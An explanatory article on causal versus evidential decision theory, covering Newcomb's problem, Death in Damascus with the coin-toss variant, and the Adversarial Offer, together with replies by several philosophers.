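# Cases in which causal decision theorists take losing bets or refuse useful hedges

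## Causal and evidential choice, and what a voluntary loss adds

Causal decision theory (CDT) says that an agent should choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, roughly the act whose effects she expects to be best. Its main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on performing them, so an act can also score well because it is evidence of something good that it doesn't cause. Defenders of CDT and EDT are called causalists and evidentialists, respectively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, CDT is the prevailing view among philosophers who distinguish the two theories.

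In most decisions the theories agree. Studying for an exam raises a student's chance of passing, and it is also good evidence that she will pass. The theories disagree when an act is correlated with a good or bad state of the world but doesn't cause it. Critics of CDT have used such situations to construct choices in which a causalist buys a box that is probably empty, accepts two bets that together must lose, pays to escape her own later choice, or refuses a cheap hedge against near-certain death. Causalists reply that the setup is unfair, that nobody could predict people so well, that the critic has cut the agent's deliberation short, or that the critic has mistaken separate choices for one plan. Much of this dispute goes back to a puzzle from the 1960s.

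### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the puzzle in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it forecast that she would one-box. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers.

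| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose that she values money in proportion to its amount. Conditional on taking one box, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000. Conditional on taking both, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An evidentialist therefore takes one box. (The predictor need not be anything like this good. With these prizes, one-boxing comes out ahead on the evidentialist's reckoning once the accuracy passes 50.05%.)

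A causalist compares the two rows within each column. Two-boxing yields $1,000 more in each column, and nothing the agent does now can change which column she is in. One-boxing is dominated, meaning that a single alternative (here, two-boxing) is better whatever the predictor forecast, so the causalist takes both boxes.

Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, gives the two quantities in a form that makes the difference easy to see. Let C be the agent's credence function, which assigns each proposition her degree of belief in it, and let u(w) be the utility of a possible world w. The quantity that an evidentialist maximizes is

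V(a) = Σ C(w | a) · u(w), summed over worlds w.

Each world's utility counts in proportion to how likely that world is given that she performs act a. The quantity that a causalist maximizes is

U(a) = Σ C(k) · V(a and k), summed over dependency hypotheses k.

A dependency hypothesis, as the philosopher David Lewis used the term, is a full statement of how what the agent cares about depends causally on her present act. Two dependency hypotheses matter in Newcomb's problem. On the first, the million is in the box, so one-boxing would bring $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. On the second, the box is empty, so one-boxing would bring $0 and two-boxing $1,000. If x is her credence that the million is there, then U(one-boxing) = 1,000,000x and U(two-boxing) = 1,000,000x + 1,000, so U is $1,000 higher for two-boxing whatever x is.

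V can also be written as a sum over dependency hypotheses: V(a) = Σ C(k | a) · V(a and k). It then differs from U only in the weights. The evidentialist weights each hypothesis by her credence in it given the act, and the causalist by her unconditional credence in it. U therefore ignores what the act reveals about how things already stood, such as what was predicted. It still counts any influence the act has, as studying influences an exam result, because k specifies what each act would bring about. Causalists want to exclude the evidence about how things already stood, since otherwise one-boxing gets credit for a million dollars that it does nothing to produce. They accuse the evidentialist of "managing the news", which Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, summarizes as favouring acts that bring good news even when they make the world worse.

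*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, presents an argument for the causalist side. In it, a friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque one is empty or holds the million. You know her advice before she gives it, so it seems that you should follow it even if she does not exist.

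Evidentialists are not persuaded, because they think this column-by-column reasoning is not always valid. A lazy student could reason that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Everyone agrees that this is a mistake, but the two camps explain it differently. Causalists say the student wrongly treats passing as settled when studying affects it. Weirich (2015), in a review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* by the evidentialist philosopher Arif Ahmed, reports Ahmed's view that dominance reasoning is safe only when the acts are not evidence about the states in the columns. Newcomb's problem meets the causalists' condition for dominance reasoning but not Ahmed's, so neither side can use dominance to persuade the other.

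The same structure can arise without a highly accurate predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects each choose whether to confess, and whatever the other does, each gets a shorter sentence by confessing. In Schwarz's version, a suspect who confesses gets five years if her partner confesses and none if her partner stays silent. If she stays silent, she gets eight years or one, respectively. Suppose the two think alike, so she is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Her expected sentence is then four years given that she confesses and 2.4 years given that she stays silent. An evidentialist with no concern for her partner stays silent, and a causalist confesses.

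### Choices that will not settle

In Newcomb's problem a causalist can make up her mind and stay content with her choice, but other predictors can make this impossible. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1978) gives the standard example, adapted from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was always in Aleppo. In Gibbard and Harper's version, the man knows that Death works from an appointment book, made up weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions. The man dies if and only if the book correctly states which city he will be in.

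Give survival a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and let x be the man's credence that the book lists Aleppo. Then U(Aleppo) = 1 − x and U(Damascus) = x, so he should go wherever he thinks Death is less likely to be. But as he becomes inclined towards Aleppo, he gains evidence that the book lists Aleppo, so x rises above one half and Damascus becomes the better choice. If he then leans towards Damascus, the same thing happens in reverse. An evidentialist avoids this problem because she has already taken account of what each choice would reveal. She finds both cities equally bad and may pick either.

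An act is ratifiable if, according to CDT, it is still best once the agent is sure that she will choose it. Richard Jeffrey, who gave EDT its standard form, introduced the idea to make his own theory agree with causalist verdicts. Two-boxing is ratifiable because an agent who is certain that she will take both boxes, and so nearly certain that the opaque box is empty, still does better by taking both. One-boxing is not ratifiable, nor is going to either city in Death in Damascus.

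Many causalists conclude that in such cases the theory should apply to the agent's state of mind and not only to her acts. They look for an equilibrium of deliberation, a state of decision or indecision that she has no reason to leave. For the man in Damascus, this is the state in which x is exactly one half, because the two cities then look equally good to him.

The two options can balance even when the agent is more inclined towards one of them. Schwarz's *CDT for reflective agents* works through a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, in which the agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like that unless she is one herself, and she believes that only a psychopath would press. Pressing is worth 10 if she is not a psychopath and −90 if she is, and doing nothing is worth 0. At the start she is confident that she is not a psychopath, so pressing looks attractive. As she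 becomes more inclined to press, she grows more confident that she is one. The options balance when she is 10% inclined to press and so 10% confident that she is a psychopath, because 0.1 × (−90) + 0.9 × 10 = 0. Pressing looks better than doing nothing below 10%, and worse above it.

Philosophers disagree about what it means to be "10% inclined". On one view, indecision is a distinct psychological state, from which a chancy process below conscious reasoning eventually produces an act. On another, it is just the agent's uncertainty about what she will do. Ahmed objects that an agent seems to have given up her agency if she is 90% confident of doing one thing but finds the alternative exactly as good. Schwarz answers with the example of a hungry donkey between two equally good stacks of hay. The donkey can resolve to eat from the left-hand stack, and be confident that it will, without thinking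 that stack any better.

There can also be more than one equilibrium, and the only ratifiable act may be less attractive than another equilibrium. In a case from Schwarz's textbook, an agent must take one of three boxes. The transparent box holds £100, and the contents of the red and green boxes depend on a demon's prediction of her choice. If the demon predicted red, the red box holds £120 and the green box £130. If it predicted green, the red box holds £90 and the green box £70. If it predicted transparent, both hold £100. Red is not ratifiable, since an agent sure of taking red would rather have green. Green is not ratifiable either. Transparent is, since an agent sure of taking it expects £100 from every box. But an agent who is two-thirds inclined to red and one-third to green is also in equilibrium, and in that state red and green each have a causal expected utility of £110. Schwarz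 holds that only the best equilibria are rationally acceptable. Others would accept every equilibrium, or only those that the agent could reach by suitable deliberation.

Critics of CDT often present ratifiability and equilibrium as amendments to an "orthodox" theory on which the agent simply maximizes U using the credences she had before she began to deliberate. Schwarz replies that nobody has ever defended that theory, and suggests calling it "strawman CDT". If Schwarz is right, a critic cannot determine the causalist's choice just by stipulating the agent's credences and computing U. The critic must also check that the agent could still have those credences when she acts.

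### From "Why ain'cha rich?" to voluntary loss

The oldest complaint against CDT is that two-boxers predictably do worse in Newcomb's problem, leaving with $11,000 on average while one-boxers leave with $990,000. If two-boxers are so smart, why ain'cha rich? Lewis gave the standard answer in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, which is that two-boxers never had the chance to get a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational" before they chose. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, spells out the options. A one-boxer who got $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who got $1,000 would otherwise have had nothing. On this view, comparing their winnings doesn't show who chose better, because they had different options.

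Lewis did not think this answer should convert anyone. An evidentialist cannot agree that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, because on her theory a credible promise of a large enough reward makes a choice rational. He wrote, "So it's a standoff". Schwarz reaches a similar verdict. Whether one-boxers do better "in the same situation" depends on whether that means having the same information or facing the same boxes, and he finds no neutral way to decide.

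This is why critics went looking for a different kind of case. A two-boxer may leave Newcomb's problem poorer than a one-boxer, but she does not leave it poorer than she arrived. Nor can anyone turn the game into a loss by charging for entry. As Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, point out, a causalist who foresees that the opaque box will be empty will not pay more than $1,000 to play. (With a predictor who is right only 99% of the time, her limit rises to $11,000, because of the small chance that she gets the million as well. She still pays no more than she expects to get back.)

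A voluntary loss is a loss of money, sure or in expectation, that the agent takes on when she could have declined and lost nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer give two reasons for thinking it worse than missing out on a prize. The first concerns fairness. For any decision theory, one can imagine someone who pays people for following a different theory, so no theory can be expected to earn the most in every situation. But such a person can only withhold a reward. He has no general way to make people hand over money when they are free to refuse, so a causalist who does hand it over cannot attribute her loss simply to the prizes on offer.

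Their second reason is practical. When someone voluntarily loses money to another person, the other person profits, so anyone able to predict causalists well enough has a motive to exploit them, for instance by selling them boxes that are probably empty. Nobody has much reason to play the predictor in Newcomb's problem, who almost always gives away at least $1,000. If that were the only problem case, someone could think one-boxing rational and still live by CDT, on the grounds that nobody ever meets the predictor and the expected cost of two-boxing is therefore negligible.

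Causalists and evidentialists disagree about what an agent should expect from her own act, so the phrase "in expectation" needs care. A causalist who buys a box does so because she assigns the purchase a positive U. A critic who calls the purchase a losing one is using credences conditional on the act. The causalist can object that this is the evidentialist's standard, but her objection is weaker than it sounds, because she too will think the box is probably empty once she has paid and taken note of her choice.

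To avoid the argument over expectations, critics have tried to construct Dutch books, which are sets of bets that the agent finds acceptable one by one when offered, but that together lose money however things turn out. One can see that such a set is a bad deal without a theory of expected utility. But the bets usually come one after another, and an agent who foresees the second may decline the first. Sophisticated choice means choosing now in light of what one expects to choose later. For example, someone who knows that she will pay a fee to return a coat tomorrow does not buy it today. A sophisticated causalist predicts her own later decision as she would any other fact about the world. This helps her avoid some sure losses, but it can also lead her to pay to guard against her own later choices.

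In some cases against CDT, the agent is already in serious trouble, and the objection is that she turns down a cheap and effective way of improving her chances, not that she voluntarily loses money. In the simplest of these cases, the man in Damascus has a coin whose toss Death cannot predict.

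## Dicing with Death: refusing to pay for a coin toss

Arif Ahmed published this version of the Damascus story in a 2014 article called "Dicing with Death". As before, Death's appointment book already names the city where he predicts the traveller will be, and she dies if she goes there. *On Dicing with Death* (Lu 2018) retells the story with a merchant who offers her a coin. For a small fee, she can toss it and go to Aleppo if it lands heads or Damascus if it lands tails. Death has foreseen whether she will accept the offer, but the toss is indeterministic, so he cannot foresee how the coin will land.

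An evidentialist pays to toss the coin, but a causalist refuses. If the traveller chooses a city herself, Death will almost certainly be waiting there, but if she follows the coin, he will be in the other city half the time. Ahmed objects that a causalist, to save a tiny fee, turns down a hedge that would raise her chance of survival from about 0 to about 1/2.

### Why the coin is never the causalist's best option

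Give survival a utility of 10 and death a utility of 0, and let the fee cost d, a small positive amount. The result depends on where Death is and how the coin lands. (The merchant can toss the coin even if the traveller declines, so the way it lands can count as a fact that does not depend on her choice.)

| | Death in Aleppo, heads | Death in Aleppo, tails | Death in Damascus, heads | Death in Damascus, tails |
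|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay for the coin | −d | 10 − d | 10 − d | −d |

Let x be her credence that Death is in Aleppo. The coin is fair and Death could not foresee the toss, so heads and tails are equally likely wherever he is. Then:

U(Aleppo) = 10(1 − x)

U(Damascus) = 10x

U(coin) = x(5 − d) + (1 − x)(5 − d) = 5 − d

The values of the two cities add up to 10 whatever x is, so at least one city is always worth 5 or more. The coin is always worth less than 5, so no credences about Death's whereabouts can make it the causalist's best option.

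An evidentialist evaluates each act using her credences conditional on that act. If Death is right about 99% of the people who choose a city for themselves, each city is worth 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 to her, and the coin is still worth 5 − d. She will pay any fee below 4.9, almost half of what her life is worth to her.

Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, make the same point in dollars. Their traveller values her life at $1,000 and can buy the coin for $1. One of the cities is always worth at least $500 by U, while buying the coin is worth $499. They find it hard to believe that even a firm causalist would refuse to buy it. They direct the objection at versions of CDT in which the agent deliberates until she reaches an equilibrium, and leave open whether some other version might recommend buying the coin. Given these values, a version that still ranks the three acts by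 U is unlikely to.

The causalist's reasoning here differs from her reasoning in Newcomb's problem, because neither city dominates the coin toss. Tossing the coin is better than going to Aleppo if Death is there, and better than staying in Damascus if he is there. She can argue instead that in every column the toss leaves her exactly d worse off than if she had gone straight to the city the coin picks.

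Deliberating longer does not make the coin more attractive to her. Suppose she starts out nearly sure she will toss it. If Death foresaw that, he could do no better than pick a city at random, so x is about one half and each city is worth about 5. Both cities then look slightly better than the coin, and her inclination shifts towards them. Lu shows that her deliberation can stop only when she is evenly divided between the cities and certain not to toss. In equilibrium, any option she is at all inclined towards must be at least as good as every other option, but the coin is always worse than one of the cities.

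### Joyce's reply: she already has these odds

The philosopher James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, replied to Ahmed in 2018, and Ahmed's later paper *Frustration and Delay* summarizes the reply. Suppose the traveller has reached the equilibrium and thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. She is then 50% confident that going to Aleppo is certain to save her and 50% confident that it is certain to kill her, and likewise for Damascus. She is sure that the coin gives her a 50% chance of survival. Unless she dislikes unknown odds in themselves, the three gambles should look equally good to her before she counts the fee. Joyce says that buying the coin would be "paying for what you already take yourself to have".

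Solomon's *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* (2025) defends a similar view. On his account, the coin lets the traveller exchange a credence of 0.5 that she will survive for an objective chance of 0.5. Compared with going to Aleppo, the coin cuts her chance of dying from 1 to one half if Death is there, and raises it from 0 to one half if he is in Damascus. Solomon concludes that the coin is as likely to make her situation riskier as safer, so she can reasonably be indifferent.

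He also considers whether risk aversion could justify a causalist in buying the coin. In some other cases against CDT, a causalist who gives extra weight to bad outcomes can choose a safe option that an ordinary causalist would reject. That does not work here, because a coin toss is no safer than a city where she thinks Death is as likely as not to be. Suppose she is risk-averse enough to treat a one-half chance of survival as if it were a one-quarter chance. Each city is then worth 2.5 to her in equilibrium, and the coin is worth 2.5 − d. Solomon concludes that she is indifferent because he sets the fee aside, but with any fee she would refuse the coin.

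The trouble with Joyce's reply is that the traveller knows more than these odds. Suppose again that Death is right 99% of the time. Her credence that she will survive, given that she goes to Aleppo, is then 1%, and the same holds for Damascus. If she is sure that she won't buy the coin and thinks she is equally likely to go to either city, her overall credence that she will survive is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 1%. She can think that either city would give her an even chance of survival while being almost certain that she is about to die. These beliefs are consistent because she expects to go wherever Death is, although she doesn't know which city that is.

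So she already has the odds that the merchant is selling only in the sense that each city, considered by itself, offers her what the coin offers. She expects to survive half the time only if she pays. Solomon's comparison has the same limitation. Compared with going to Aleppo, the coin is equally likely to raise or lower her risk, but it is almost certain to be less risky than going to whichever city she would in fact have chosen. A causalist will answer that buying the coin does not move Death, and that her poor prospects without it merely reflect a correlation between her movements and his. That position is consistent, but it means that Joyce's remark will persuade only someone who already agrees that such correlations do not matter.

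Joyce also explains why people want to buy the coin. *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, Gallow's review of the book in which Joyce's reply appeared, presents a version of the case with a much weaker predictor. An evil genius, who is only 60% reliable, predicted which of two vials you would choose and poisoned that one. You must drink one of them, and you may either choose it yourself or pay a pittance to let a coin that she cannot predict choose for you. The coin lowers your probability of drinking poison from 60% to 50%, which seems well worth a pittance, but CDT forbids paying.

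Joyce accepts that neither vial is ratifiable and that deliberation leaves you evenly divided between them. He says you should simply "pick", by which he means selecting one of several equally good options through a process that ignores their utilities. Because the process ignores utilities, you don't reopen the question every time you lean one way.

Joyce then contrasts this choice with a similar one in two stages. You first decide whether to pay to follow the coin, and you choose between the vials only if you decline. A sophisticated causalist cannot yet choose a vial at the first stage, so she predicts her later choice. She expects a 60% chance of poison if she leaves the choice to her later self and a 50% chance if she follows the coin, so she pays. Joyce suggests that people who want to pay in the original case have confused it with the two-stage one.

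Gallow, who calls himself a lapsed causal decision theorist and says he wanted to be convinced, does not see why the two cases should be treated differently. In both, reasoning stops and an arational process takes over. That process is still in the future while you are reasoning, and it tends to select the poison. The only difference is that one case includes a further round of deliberation before the pick. Joyce can say that in the original case your options are the left vial and the right vial, and that "picking between them" is not a third option whose prospects you could assess. Gallow finds this odd, because CDT then permits you to leave the choice to a process that it would forbid you to choose if that process were an option.

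The objection carries over to Damascus, where the stakes are higher. If the merchant sold the coin only today and the traveller had to choose a city tomorrow, a causalist who expected to be found would pay nearly 5 for it. If he offers it at the moment when she must choose, she will not pay a penny. The coin gives her the same protection on both days. (Ahmed later built a case in which a causalist declines a free $1,000, and he argues that Joyce's reply fails there even if it succeeds here.)

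### Can Death foresee how indecision resolves?

In a 2017 blog post also called *Dicing with death*, Schwarz starts from the same equilibrium but asks what happens after the traveller reaches it. Something other than deliberation must then break the tie, and it will look like chance to her. In *CDT for reflective agents* he suggests that she fully controls her state of indecision but has only probabilistic control over what her body then does. The philosopher William Harper wrote that such an agent "will have reasoned herself into becoming a chance device".

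If that is right, the traveller may already have the equivalent of a coin in her head, for free. It helps her only if Death cannot foresee how it will land. Ahmed's argument assumes that Death can foresee this but not how the merchant's coin will land. Schwarz works through all four combinations of whether Death can foresee each coin, and gives the average payoff to a follower of each theory, assuming that Death perfectly predicts anything he can foresee.

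| Can Death foresee the coin toss? | Can Death foresee how indecision resolves? | Average payoff under CDT | Average payoff under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5 | 5 − d |
| Yes | No | 5 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 5 − d |
| Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The causalist's scores apply if she ends up undecided between the cities. She then survives half the time if Death cannot foresee which one she will end up going to, and never if he can. The evidentialist buys the coin if Death cannot foresee the toss. If he can, the coin is useless, so she decides on a city and dies there. By Schwarz's count, two of the four versions are counterexamples to EDT, one is a draw, and only one looks bad for CDT.

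The count favours CDT less than it seems to. Where the causalist does better, it is because her indecision gives her a random choice for free. An evidentialist who could use the same process would value it at 5 and prefer it to paying the merchant. She scores less only because her options do not include staying undecided and seeing what happens. A counterexample also needs only one coherent version, and Ahmed intended the third, in which Death can foresee how the traveller's indecision resolves but not how the coin lands.

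Schwarz replies to that version that CDT does not tell the traveller to be undecided. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a comparison between each option and the agent's current indecision, which he valued at the average of the options she was wavering between. Schwarz thinks this valuation is often but not always correct. Indecision is worse than that average if, for example, it causes severe pain, or if Death can foresee how it will resolve. If the traveller is evenly divided between the cities, she is sure to die, so her state is worth 0, although each city taken by itself is worth 5. Both cities and the coin are better than remaining undecided, so her indecision is not an equilibrium.

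No other state is an equilibrium either. Neither city is ratifiable, and adding some inclination to toss the coin does not change this. If she is 10% inclined to Aleppo and 90% inclined to the coin, her state is worth 0.9 × (5 − d), which is less than 4.5. Her credence that Death is in Aleppo is 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, so staying in Damascus is worth 5.5. If she is certain that she will toss the coin, Death is equally likely to be in either city, so she could go straight to Aleppo and have the same chance of survival without paying the fee. CDT therefore licenses none of the three choices and no state of indecision between them, which Schwarz calls "a little awkward".

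Schwarz tries to make this view more palatable with a more extreme case, in which you lose your arms if you toss the coin. An evidentialist still tosses it, provided that losing her arms is less than half as bad as dying. But if you are confident that you will toss, you are also confident that Death chose his city without knowing where you would go, so going straight to Aleppo would give you the same chance of surviving and you would keep your arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume that one of the three options must be rational and can see that going to either city is not. That inference fails if none of the options is rational.

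The example can also support EDT, since people do agree to amputations that greatly improve their chance of living, and the coin replaces near-certain death with an even chance of survival. A causalist will say that an amputation makes survival more likely whereas the coin does not, but that only restates the disagreement between the two theories. The example shows how much EDT would have an agent sacrifice for the coin, but it doesn't show that this is too much.

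Schwarz also concedes a good deal to the critic. Even if no state is an equilibrium, some are better than others. A traveller who has resolved to toss the coin is in a state worth 5 − d, while one who has resolved on a city, or is torn between the two, is in a state worth 0. If CDT needs a further rule for choosing among non-equilibrium states, and that rule is to take the best one, then the causalist buys the coin, and she will give up her arms for it on the same condition as the evidentialist.

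In *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz returned to the problem but did not settle it. He lists several possible responses to cases with no equilibrium: every option is forbidden and the agent faces a rational dilemma, decision theory gives no answer, it is indeterminate what she may do, or there is a backup rule. To test these, he removes the coin and supposes that Death foresees the outcome of indecision 100% of the time but a straight decision only 60% of the time. He says it is tempting to tell the agent to make a straight decision for either city, since that gives her a 40% chance of survival and indecision gives her none. She will think the other city would have been better, but she knows she would have thought the same had she chosen that one. Similar reasoning favours the coin in Ahmed's case.

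Treating indecision as mere uncertainty about one's act, as the philosopher Frank Arntzenius does, might avoid the problem. CDT then tells the traveller only how confident to be that she will go to each city. But Schwarz wants a decision theory to work as instructions for building an ideal agent, which must cover what the agent does as well as what she believes about it. He also doubts that Arntzenius's approach removes the difficulty, because somebody could punish uncertainty itself. For example, Death's sister might strike down anyone who ends deliberation unsure of what they will do.

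In a comment on the post, Gallow argued that treating indecision as a further option would make the theory contradict itself. An equilibrium would exclude an option that guarantees death, so it would consist of equal inclinations to the two cities. But having equal inclinations is being undecided, so the theory would both require and forbid indecision. Schwarz agreed that indecision is not a further option, but held that it can still be the solution to a decision problem. Anyone who allows this must count whatever is bad about being undecided, including what a predictor can foresee. Being evenly divided is then no longer an equilibrium, and the contradiction disappears.

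### Where Death's power could come from

Lu accepts Ahmed's proof that the causalist never buys the coin, but denies that she ought to buy it, partly because she doesn't need to pay for randomness. She should turn herself into a chance device if she can, and otherwise she could toss a penny of her own. Ahmed's case therefore requires that nothing the traveller can use for free is as unpredictable as the merchant's coin. Lu thinks this requirement needs an explanation of how Death makes his predictions. Without one, it is unclear how anybody could coherently believe that Death foresees how her deliberation ends when she cannot.

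Lu considers two accounts of how Death might predict the traveller's choice. In the first, Death fits statistical models to her past behaviour. Lu replies that meeting Death is a singular event, so there are no past data on it. A traveller who had met him before would probably be dead, and one who had survived many such meetings would have good reason to think him a poor predictor. In the second, Death knows all her beliefs and desires and simulates her thinking. Lu objects that the traveller's reasoning stops at the equilibrium, evenly divided between the cities, so a perfect simulation would stop there too.

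The objection to the simulation story holds if Death copies only the traveller's reasoning, but it fails if Death copies everything that produces her act. What looks like chance to her may be a deterministic process that she cannot observe. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) sets Death in Damascus in a deterministic world, where Death predicts behaviour from a detailed observation of the world's past state. A causalist there can use a source of "pseudorandomness", which she cannot predict but Death can. Soares and Levinstein use the same idea to explain the coin case. They suppose that Death runs a copy, or a near copy, of whatever procedure the traveller uses to decide. If the copy includes the process that breaks ties, it will break them in the same way. The merchant's coin is truly indeterministic, so no copy of the traveller would reveal how it lands. Together,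 these assumptions describe the third combination in Schwarz's table without contradiction.

The predictor need not be so powerful, either. With Gallow's vials, a reliability of 60% is enough to make the coin worth a tenth of the value of your life to an evidentialist. People who try to choose at random often fall into habits, so a statistical model could plausibly predict their choices somewhat better than chance, even for a choice they have never faced before. The evil genius does have to predict what people pick when reasoning doesn't settle the choice, as well as the decisions they reach by reasoning.

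*When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), a more recent paper on Newcomb's problem, bears on the complaint about free randomness. It points out that Nozick had the predictor leave the opaque box empty for anyone he expected to randomize, and it calls a ban on randomizing an unmotivated restriction, since people commonly randomize in games. But it also distinguishes an unpredictable physical process from "randomization" by internal mental operations. Ahmed's case depends on that distinction. He lets the traveller randomize but charges her for randomness that Death cannot predict. Lu's traveller could toss her own penny, but the toss will not protect her if Death can predict her hand movements well enough to foresee how the penny lands.

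Lu gives a further argument, granting that Death has his power and that the traveller has no free chance device. It compares two penalty kicks, each against a goalkeeper who has saved 99% of the penalties he has faced. In both cases, the kicker's coach has given her a gadget with a button. Pressing it delivers a small electric shock that randomizes the direction of her kick without affecting its force or precision, and leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper reads her muscles and face as she comes up to the ball. Everyone agrees that she should press the button at the moment of the kick, and CDT recommends this too, because the shock spoils the information he is about to use. In the second case, he makes his prediction when she steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes. Lu holds that pressing the button now would only give her a scar. According to Lu, people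 want to buy the merchant's coin because they imagine that Death is like the first goalkeeper, when he is really like the second.

Some people plausibly make this mistake. But the second goalkeeper also saves 99% of penalties, and if he cannot predict the gadget, kickers score about half the time with it and about once in a hundred without it. Someone who knows that, and knows that his eyes are shut, may still want to press the button. She understands when he made his prediction but thinks that the record matters, which Lu denies, so the example does not take the argument much further than Newcomb's problem does.

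Lu grants that causalists will fare badly if the case is genuine and they cannot randomize for free. The defence is then a version of the usual answer to "Why ain'cha rich?", that Death has put the traveller in a bad situation and she can only make the best of it. But that answer relied on one-boxers and two-boxers having different options, whereas the traveller has the same three options, with the same payoffs, as an evidentialist in her place. Wherever Death is, going to one city would save her, going to the other would kill her, and paying a small fee for the coin toss would give her an even chance of survival. The evidentialist survives about half the time.

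## The Adversarial Offer: buying a box that is probably empty

The buyer in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, unlike the traveller in Damascus, is in no danger beforehand, so a causalist can't say that she merely fails to improve a bad situation. A seller offers her two closed boxes at $1 each, and she may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller forecast her choice and put $3 in each box that he expected her not to take. If he expected her to buy box 1, only box 2 holds money, and if he expected her to walk away, both boxes do. Buyer and seller both believe that his forecasts are right 75% of the time. She values money in proportion to its amount, and she has no coin or other random device that he cannot predict.

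| | Seller forecast box 1 | Seller forecast box 2 | Seller forecast neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Suppose she buys box 1. It contains $3 only if the seller's forecast was wrong, which happens 25% of the time, so her average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The same is true of box 2. The seller therefore makes an average of 25 cents per sale. An evidentialist calculates her expected return this way, so she buys neither box.

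A causalist ignores what buying a box would reveal about the forecast. She asks how likely each box is to hold money, given what she believes before she chooses. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be her credences that the seller forecast box 1, box 2 and neither. They add up to 1. Each box holds money unless the seller forecast that she would buy it, so:

P(money in box 1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in box 2) = p₀ + p₁

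The two probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1, so they cannot both be below one half. At least one box therefore has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to her in expectation, a gain of at least $0.50 after she pays the $1 price, so she will buy a box whatever she believes about the seller's forecast.

The arithmetic resembles that of the merchant's coin, where the sum of the two cities' values was always too high for both to be worse than the toss. As in that case, the causalist cannot appeal to dominance, because although some box is better than walking away in every column of the table, it is not the same box in each. To conclude that she should buy, she has to average over the columns using definite credences about the forecast.

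To see how she can accept such a deal, suppose she is sure she will buy a box and thinks she is equally likely to choose either one. Suppose also that when the seller is wrong, he is equally likely to have forecast either of the other two options. Then p₀ is 12.5%, each box has a 56.25% chance of holding money, and buying either one looks like a gain of about 69 cents. Yet she is also 75% confident that whichever box she buys will be empty. Once she has paid for box 1, she agrees with the seller that it is worth only 75 cents, and she thinks box 2 is 87.5% likely to be full. She could have foreseen before she paid that she would regret her choice.

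Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". People who bet against insiders often lose, but this buyer loses even if the seller knows no more about the boxes than she does. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside.

### How well the seller must predict

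The seller needs very little skill at prediction, which weakens the objection that nobody could predict a causalist well enough to set up the offer. Since she will buy one of the boxes, he could fill one at random and be right half the time. Suppose he is right with probability 1/2 + e, where e is small and positive. Let M be the prize he puts in the box that he expects her to leave. She values at least one box at M/2 or more, so she will pay the $1 price if M is more than $2. He pays out (1/2 − e) × M on average, so he makes an average profit if M is less than $2/(1 − 2e). That limit is above $2, so he can always choose a prize large enough that she buys and small enough that he profits.

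| Seller's accuracy | Prize must be between | Example prize | Buyer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $2 and $4 | $3.00 | 25 cents |
| 60% | $2 and $2.50 | $2.20 | 12 cents |
| 55% | $2 and $2.22 | $2.10 | 5.5 cents |
| 51% | $2 and $2.04 | $2.02 | 1 cent |

In the 55% case, the box she buys holds $2.10 45% of the time, so it is worth 94.5 cents on average. She pays a dollar for it, expecting to gain at least 5 cents. If each box cost $1,000 and the prize were scaled up in proportion, she would lose $55 on average. She would have to be completely unpredictable to be safe from every such offer.

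Most people are predictable in choices like this. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which players also try to do what their opponent does not expect but often fall into patterns. They cite an online program that predicts its human opponents' moves from their past ones. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds, with 61% more wins than losses.

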